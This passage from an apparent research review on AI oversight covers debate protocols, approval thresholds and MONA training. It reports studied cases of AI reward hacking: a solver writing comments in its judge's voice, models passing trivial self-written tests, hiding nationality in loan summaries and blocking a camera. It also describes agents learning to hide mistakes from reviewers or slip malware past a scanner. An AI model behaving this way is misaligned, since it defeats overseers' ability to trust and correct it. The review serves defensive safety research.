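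Judges were also right more often when the true side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But there were only four stories, and in each one the same side always went first, so the difference could easily come from two of the stories being easier.

The wrong side probably has the rhetorical advantage in a debate over the door-handle replies, because the case for reassurance takes one sentence ("a frightened person asked a simple question and deserves an answer"), while the case against it needs several paragraphs and a few technical terms.

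### Which mistakes debate removes

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a format closer to rating. One AI system writes an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI judge marks the answer right or wrong. Neither the first system nor the critic has to defend a position it would not have chosen. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

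Debate helped in three of the five model combinations that Elasky and colleagues tried. In those three, it cut false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with letting the first system argue alone, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. They consider false approvals the right error to reduce, because approving a bad answer reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. That holds if false rejections are random, but if raters reject the supportive reply every time, training will remove it.

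The critic does little to stop raters from rejecting correct replies, because it mainly finds faults, and a rater who already dislikes a reply doesn't need help with that. On the logic puzzles, it was the one-sided explanation that helped judges recognise correct answers, but it also made them accept more wrong ones, as the lone adviser did for Rahman's human judges.

The one partial exception was Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge. It tended to reject correct puzzle answers when it saw them without any argument, and the biggest change in its verdicts after a debate was that it accepted more of them. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to correcting false rejection, but the judge was a capable model that could check a puzzle for itself.

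Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two combinations where debate failed, judges checked less after hearing a critic. One model worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

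A lay rater can't check the door-handle reply in that way. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but the evidence on whether reassurance makes OCD worse comes from patients the rater can't observe. The rater can only check that a study exists and that its results match the debater's claim. Debaters should therefore have to quote their sources, as Rahman's did, and raters should be able to open them.

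A sandwiching experiment could show how much of this carries over. Researchers could use the test that describes the user both with and without OCD, and give lay raters either no help, a correct explanation, a misleading explanation, or a debate. If an explanation moved raters towards the supportive reply under both descriptions, it would not have taught them to recognise when that reply is correct.

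### Debate used in training

These experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. A debater trained to win is rewarded according to the judge's verdict, so it can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Early attempts to train debaters didn't clearly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on questions about stories.

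Two projects from 2026 found that debate had benefits but that the judge could also be exploited. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues used debate to train models on mathematics problems. The answers became more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful. Extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to fool, but optimising the critic along with the proposer added little.

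*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. One copy of a model, called Alice, solves mathematics problems. In the baseline, a weaker AI judge reads the solution and votes on whether the answer is right, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, another copy, Bob, writes a short critique before the judge votes, and Bob's reward is the remaining share. The judge never changes, and the researchers use the true answers only to measure progress.

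In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. Alice learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. With debate, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while the baseline peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and direct training.

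The stability matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training to avoid a collapse. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as RLHF usually does with human raters, made results worse because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness.

Debate needed a strict word limit to work. Without one, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem, including the ones Alice had solved correctly. The limits that worked ranged from 50 to 150 words, which is enough to point out an arithmetic slip but leaves little room to explain why a kind reply can harm someone.

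The researchers instructed some versions of Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. Bob often did so early in training, but it received more reward whenever Alice lost, and eventually it hardly ever conceded that a solution was correct. A critic trained this way on mental health replies would probably learn to attack the supportive reply by repeating what lay raters already think.

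In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. Progress was slow, even though Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues think that the judge changed its mind too rarely, or that its verdicts were too erratic, for Bob to learn from them. The test used mathematics, where a judge can at least follow the steps. They expect truth to be harder to tell from plausible argument on questions that are harder to check.

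### A protocol for a judge with blind spots

Another approach is to assume that the judge will be wrong about some questions and try to stop debaters from exploiting those errors. In 2025 Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI sketched a protocol for cases where the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction of questions and nobody knows which ones.

It builds on a version of debate in which the debaters break a large claim into smaller and smaller questions until they reach ones that a person can answer directly. Alice argues that the claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. The protocol adds a special power for Bob:

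1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones on which people can't be trusted.
2. To check that the rule isn't too broad, someone draws questions at random from an agreed pool. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of them. If ε is 1%, that is about 100 in a sample of 10,000.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual and put their small questions to the human judge.
4. If Bob's rule doesn't mark a question, the judge's answer stands. If it does, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes.
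5. Alice wins only if her argument still holds.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim that seems true only because people are wrong about some key question. If their mistakes make up no more than ε of the pool, Bob can mark exactly those questions, correct the answers, and win. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the claim still holds no matter which fraction ε of the answers is wrong.

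A rule covering every question would be far too long to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Each time a question comes up, someone asks Cliff whether to mark it, then resets Cliff to the frozen state so that Cliff can't adjust the rule to suit the argument. But this requires Cliff to work out a great deal in advance.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could set ε. Many of the questions people would want to ask have no known answers, so an experiment can't show how often the judge is wrong. The reply gave two options. When a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, comparing them with the judge's answers gives some idea of ε, provided the developers know what the pool of questions looks like. Otherwise, they could raise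 ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The second option "isn't amazing", according to the reply. It would base ε on how cautious the system can be while still making useful progress, which may have nothing to do with how often people are wrong.

In a second, more fundamental objection, Dai replaces the human judge with a machine that always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs. Bob can mark them all and stay well within the limit, so Alice loses even though the machine would have answered correctly. Dai asked whether this assumes that Bob chooses the rule after seeing the topic, which Bob does in the version with Cliff.

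### Do counterintuitive actions fit inside the fraction?

The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on the pool of questions used to measure it. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary questions to a chatbot concerns repeated reassurance, and people get three quarters of those wrong. Those errors make up 0.075% of all questions, well below an ε of 1%. But a debate about the door-handle reply would consist largely of such questions. If they made up half of it, people would get more than a third of the debaters' questions wrong.

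Hilton and Irving point out this difference themselves. Trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions, so a judge who is reliable on ordinary questions could be very unreliable on the ones that come up in debates. Developers can see which questions come up, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

Measuring the fraction on ordinary questions would protect people with OCD from a wrong endorsement of the reassuring reply, but not from a wrong rejection of the supportive one. If Alice claims that the reassuring reply is better, her argument depends on people's mistaken belief that answering is always kind. Bob can mark the questions on which people hold that belief, and the claim fails. But if Alice claims that the supportive reply is better, Bob can mark the same questions, along with those about the clinical evidence. With ε at 1%, his allowance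 would be ten times what he needs to mark every question about repeated reassurance. Alice would then have to argue entirely from facts too general for Bob to mark within his allowance, such as how people learn that something is safe. She might succeed, but her case would be much weaker than one based on the clinical evidence.

The protocol therefore guards against false approval but may increase false rejection. That could be sensible when the system might be trying to deceive its overseers, but it does not settle whether an overseer should ever approve an action without understanding it.

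Hilton and Irving reserve the fraction for human errors whose location is unknown, and hope that developers can deal with the known ones by other means. The errors about reassurance in OCD, fluid before surgery and peanut for babies are now known, so developers can send those questions to specialists or write the conditions into a rubric. But specialists can share an error too, as they once did about fluid, and then nobody knows to list it.

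## When should an overseer approve an action it does not understand?

In the earlier example, a lay rater objects to 150 of an AI system's 1,000 actions, and 90 of those 150 actions are correct. An overseer who overrules every objection approves the 60 wrong actions, while one who upholds every objection rejects the 90 correct ones. If the overseer can't tell the two groups apart, any rule that approves puzzling actions will also approve harmful ones.

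Overruling leads to fewer mistakes, 60 rather than 90, but the harm from one harmful action can far outweigh the benefit of one correct action.

### The approval threshold

Let p be the probability that an action is right, B the benefit if it is right, and H the harm if it is wrong. Approving it gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H, so the overseer should approve when

pB > (1 − p)H

or, rearranged,

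p > H/(H + B)

If the harm from a wrong action equals the benefit from a right one, the overseer needs to be more than 50% sure the action is right before approving it. The threshold rises to 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit, and to 99% if it is 99 times the benefit. In the example above, an action the rater objects to has a 60% chance of being right, which is enough in the first case but not in the other two.

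B and H measure the difference from what would happen if the overseer refused, and refusing isn't always safe. If a paramedic rejects the advice to hold back fluid from the man with the stab wound, the man gets the fluid. Any harm the fluid would have done him counts towards B.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* Doctors mostly apply it by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria. Because malaria can kill quickly, a doctor may treat it even when it isn't very likely. But before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, doctors want to be nearly certain that it is cancer.

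### A case where the harm is nine times the benefit

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot for 1,000 patients with OCD. An AI system that manages the chatbot proposes that it stop answering repeated requests for reassurance and give the supportive reply instead. The clinic's manager has no clinical training and thinks this sounds cruel, but the system's odd proposals have been right about 70% of the time. If the change is right, the benefit is 1. If it is wrong, perhaps because many patients would give up on treatment, the harm is 9. (All these figures are invented.)

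Approving the change would be worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average, so the manager should refuse. Seven out of ten such proposals would be good, but the manager should still refuse all ten unless they can find out more.

The overseer could find out more by asking an OCD specialist. Suppose the specialist approves 90% of right changes and 10% of wrong ones. The overseer could also try the change on 50 patients who agree to it. Suppose such a trial succeeds for 80% of right changes and 10% of wrong ones.

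| What the manager learns | Chance that the change is right | Approve it for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 70% | No |
| The specialist approves | 95% | Yes |
| The specialist objects | 21% | No |
| The trial succeeds | 95% | Yes |
| The trial fails | 34% | No |

Doing whatever the specialist says is worth 0.36 on average, compared with 0 for refusing outright. The trial is worth about 0.18, even if the 50 patients suffer the full harm when the change is wrong. But the trial has to run long enough for patients to get past the early discomfort.

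Asking isn't always worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds a second threshold, so that doctors withhold treatment when the probability of disease is low, test when it is intermediate, and treat without testing when it is high. With this specialist, and if asking takes no time or money, the manager should refuse without asking below 50%, ask between 50% and about 99%, and approve without asking above that.

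Being able to undo a change also lowers the threshold. If the manager could reverse the change after a month, before most of the damage was done, the harm might be 2 instead of 9. The threshold would then be 67%, and the manager could approve the change without a specialist or a trial. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some of an AI agent's actions may be impossible to undo.

### Why past performance can mislead

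The manager's 70% came from the system's record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers match human oversight of AI agents to how risky and reversible an action is, and relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible, but most of a system's record is ordinary actions. In the example with 1,000 actions, the system was right in 90% of all actions but only 60% of those the rater objected to.

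Training can also make the record out of date. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Much of this work has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Training agents on human approval of such work removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

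Here is an example with invented numbers. A system makes 100 mistakes, of which 50 are obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 altogether. Training could then have either of these effects:

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Training removes mistakes as often as reviewers catch them | 5 | 45 | 9 | 41 |
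| Training replaces those mistakes with subtle ones | 5 | 95 | 14 | 86 |

In the second row, training has helped, because fewer mistakes get past reviewers. But reviewers now catch only 18% of mistakes instead of 50%, so a manager who relied on the old figure would be overconfident. In the third row, the system has learned to hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them, and the result is worse than no training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated research could end up with more errors after human review than equivalent human research, an outcome closer to the third row.

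The same thing could happen to the clinic's specialist. Training could make the system's wrong proposals more convincing, so that the specialist approved 30% of them instead of 10%. The specialist's approval would then raise the manager's confidence only from 70% to 87.5%. That is below the threshold, so the manager should refuse even proposals the specialist approves.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why an AI system's errors may be hard to find. Some don't resemble human mistakes. An agent testing whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals might, for example, put the word "scheming" in the test's file name, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. AI outputs may also share errors, because copies of a model have the same training. In the clinic example, approval from a second, independent specialist raises the chance that the change is right from 95% to 99.5%,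 but approval from an AI reviewer that always agrees with the first specialist leaves it at 95%.

The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and acknowledges that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, describes AI agents' work on ten alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits could measure, and cautions that the results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise.

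Bowkis and colleagues think carefully choosing and training reviewers would improve their judgement, but probably not enough. Like Cotra, they suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that only experts can judge.

### MONA: rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Developers could avoid training a system to make plans that its overseer doesn't understand, instead of trying to catch bad plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted.

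In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system that acts in several steps learns to choose each step for the sake of

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

With MONA, it learns to choose each step for the sake of

reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful this step will be

The overseer makes that forecast without seeing what the step leads to. A step that helps later for reasons the overseer can't foresee gets no extra reward, so training doesn't teach the system to take it.

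MONA is meant to prevent **multi-step reward hacking**, in which a system gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings with the same rewards as ordinary training, changing only whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, followed by code that didn't solve the problem. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

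In the second, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality.

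In the third, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original researchers' data for a neural-network version. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

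That overseer's forecasts were perfect, though. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to make forecasts from examples. In the best run, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training was also far shorter than the original, so the low rate may be due more to too little training than to an imperfect overseer.

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging an action without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the hidden use of nationality came back. This finding conflicts with the idea of showing raters the outcome of a conversation before they rate it. For future systems that outperform people, Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to judge actions by their expected results than by their observed ones. The overseer can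 still use evidence that doesn't come from the system's own actions, such as published clinical trials.

MONA doesn't solve the door-handle problem, because the reassuring reply is a single step. A lay overseer would predict that reassurance helps, so the system would learn to give it, while an OCD specialist would predict the opposite. The choice of overseer therefore matters more under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, but traders might spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary and bet on a high reward without telling anyone why.

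### Move 37 and the cost of MONA

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professional commentators initially thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

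Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, calls move 37 decisive and says the stone was in exactly the right place about 100 moves later. But in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a stronger modern program, writes that modern programs' assessment of the game barely changes around that move, and that other moves were about as good. So move 37 was a good move that experts mistook for a bad one, but it probably didn't win the game by itself.

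The developer also doubts that anyone could really explain the move in words, because it depends on a feel for which positions will turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. An overseer who asked AlphaGo for a justification might therefore have learned little. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a move would be difficult or impossible for a system trained with MONA to learn, because the humans judging the move couldn't have foreseen its value.

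They think this drawback is worth accepting for systems much more capable than people. In Go, the reward is exactly what the designers want, so a strange plan that wins is a good plan. Elsewhere, a strange plan that earns a high reward may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

Monitoring could make this worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to make money and starts sending out malicious software, which a scanner catches. If developers then train the agent against the scanner, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. With MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code, because doing so doesn't look useful to the overseer.

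There is also a good case against MONA, since the plans it gives up could be very valuable. If trauma specialists in 1985 had overseen a medical system trained this way, it would have earned no approval for holding back fluid, however many patients that might have saved. The experiments are also small, with only two steps in two of the three, and the researchers designed all three so that cheating would appear.

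MONA comes with no guarantee either. It removes a reason for learning harmful long-term plans, but a system could still form them for other reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this worry about short-sighted training in 2020. Developers also have to choose steps small enough that no single one is dangerous, which may be hard with a very capable system. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on systems of that time, because the risks were still limited.

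The approval threshold helps to show when an overseer should accept losing some good plans. A bad move in Go loses a game and hurts nobody, so H is about the same as B, and an overseer could reasonably let AlphaGo play any move it rated more likely to win than the alternatives. An agent that can move money or change a patient's treatment could do far more harm with one bad plan than it would do good with a good one. In that case it makes more sense to reject plans the overseer doesn't understand, at least until someone can test them another way.

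### How professions handle the same problem

Patients, judges and hospital managers often have to accept expert decisions they couldn't have made themselves. Professions have developed several safeguards for this, and AI developers could adapt most of them.

An overseer should approve an action it does not understand when the action follows a protocol that specialists approved in advance. For example, a rescuer who walks past a casualty who isn't breathing is following a triage protocol agreed before the disaster. The specialists had time to examine the evidence and write down when the rule applies, so nobody has to persuade a horrified bystander at the scene.

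Checking actions against lists written in advance is probably the easiest safeguard for an AI system to use. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes agents that check each action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of permitted ones, and ask a person only about the rest. This reduces "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests click "approve" without thinking. OCD specialists could put the supportive reply on the permitted list for users who have OCD and keep asking the same question. But the chatbot would still have to recognise those users, and no list covers a good action that nobody has thought of.

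Many hospitals use a form of peer review in which a group of specialists discusses a complicated cancer case before treatment. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a separate reviewer that checks a plan before the system acts on it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors in this role. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another, but it can intervene only once per task. It loses marks both for letting a mistake through and for disrupting an agent that would have succeeded, so it can't do well by objecting to everything that looks odd.

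*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking only the finished work misses many of the errors AI systems make, and that people need to supervise agents while they are working. Reviewers should also be as independent as possible, so a review should not rely on several copies of the same model.

Courts regularly decide whether a doctor's puzzling decision was negligent. Under a rule from a 1957 English case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if others disagree. This leaves room for unusual treatments. In 1997 the House of Lords added that a judge may reject the experts' opinion if it doesn't stand up to logical analysis.

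An AI overseer could apply a similar test by asking whether independent specialists would take the same action and whether their reasons make sense. The system shouldn't choose or replace the specialists, since a lone AI adviser persuades people of wrong answers about as effectively as right ones. Debate between AI systems imitates the cross-examination of experts in court, with mixed results so far. Consulting specialists is too slow for most chatbot replies, but it would suit a decision like the clinic's, which affects 1,000 people.

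To get informed consent, a surgeon explains the operation, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient decides. The patient has to understand what could happen to them, but doesn't need to know enough about surgery to check the surgeon's technique.

A chatbot could ask for consent too. At a calm moment, it could propose to a user with OCD that it stop answering repeated questions about contamination, and explain that this may feel worse at first and that the user can change the arrangement later. When the user asks about a door handle for the fifth time, they would already have agreed to receive a supportive reply instead of an answer. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent that works in a web browser, already asks for the user's approval before taking an irreversible or potentially harmful action, such as making a purchase.

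By consenting, the user decides how much discomfort to accept, but consent doesn't make a mistaken treatment work, so the chatbot still needs good clinical evidence. Consent also covers only people who have agreed, and a casualty who goes without surgery usually hasn't been asked, so a triage system couldn't rely on it.
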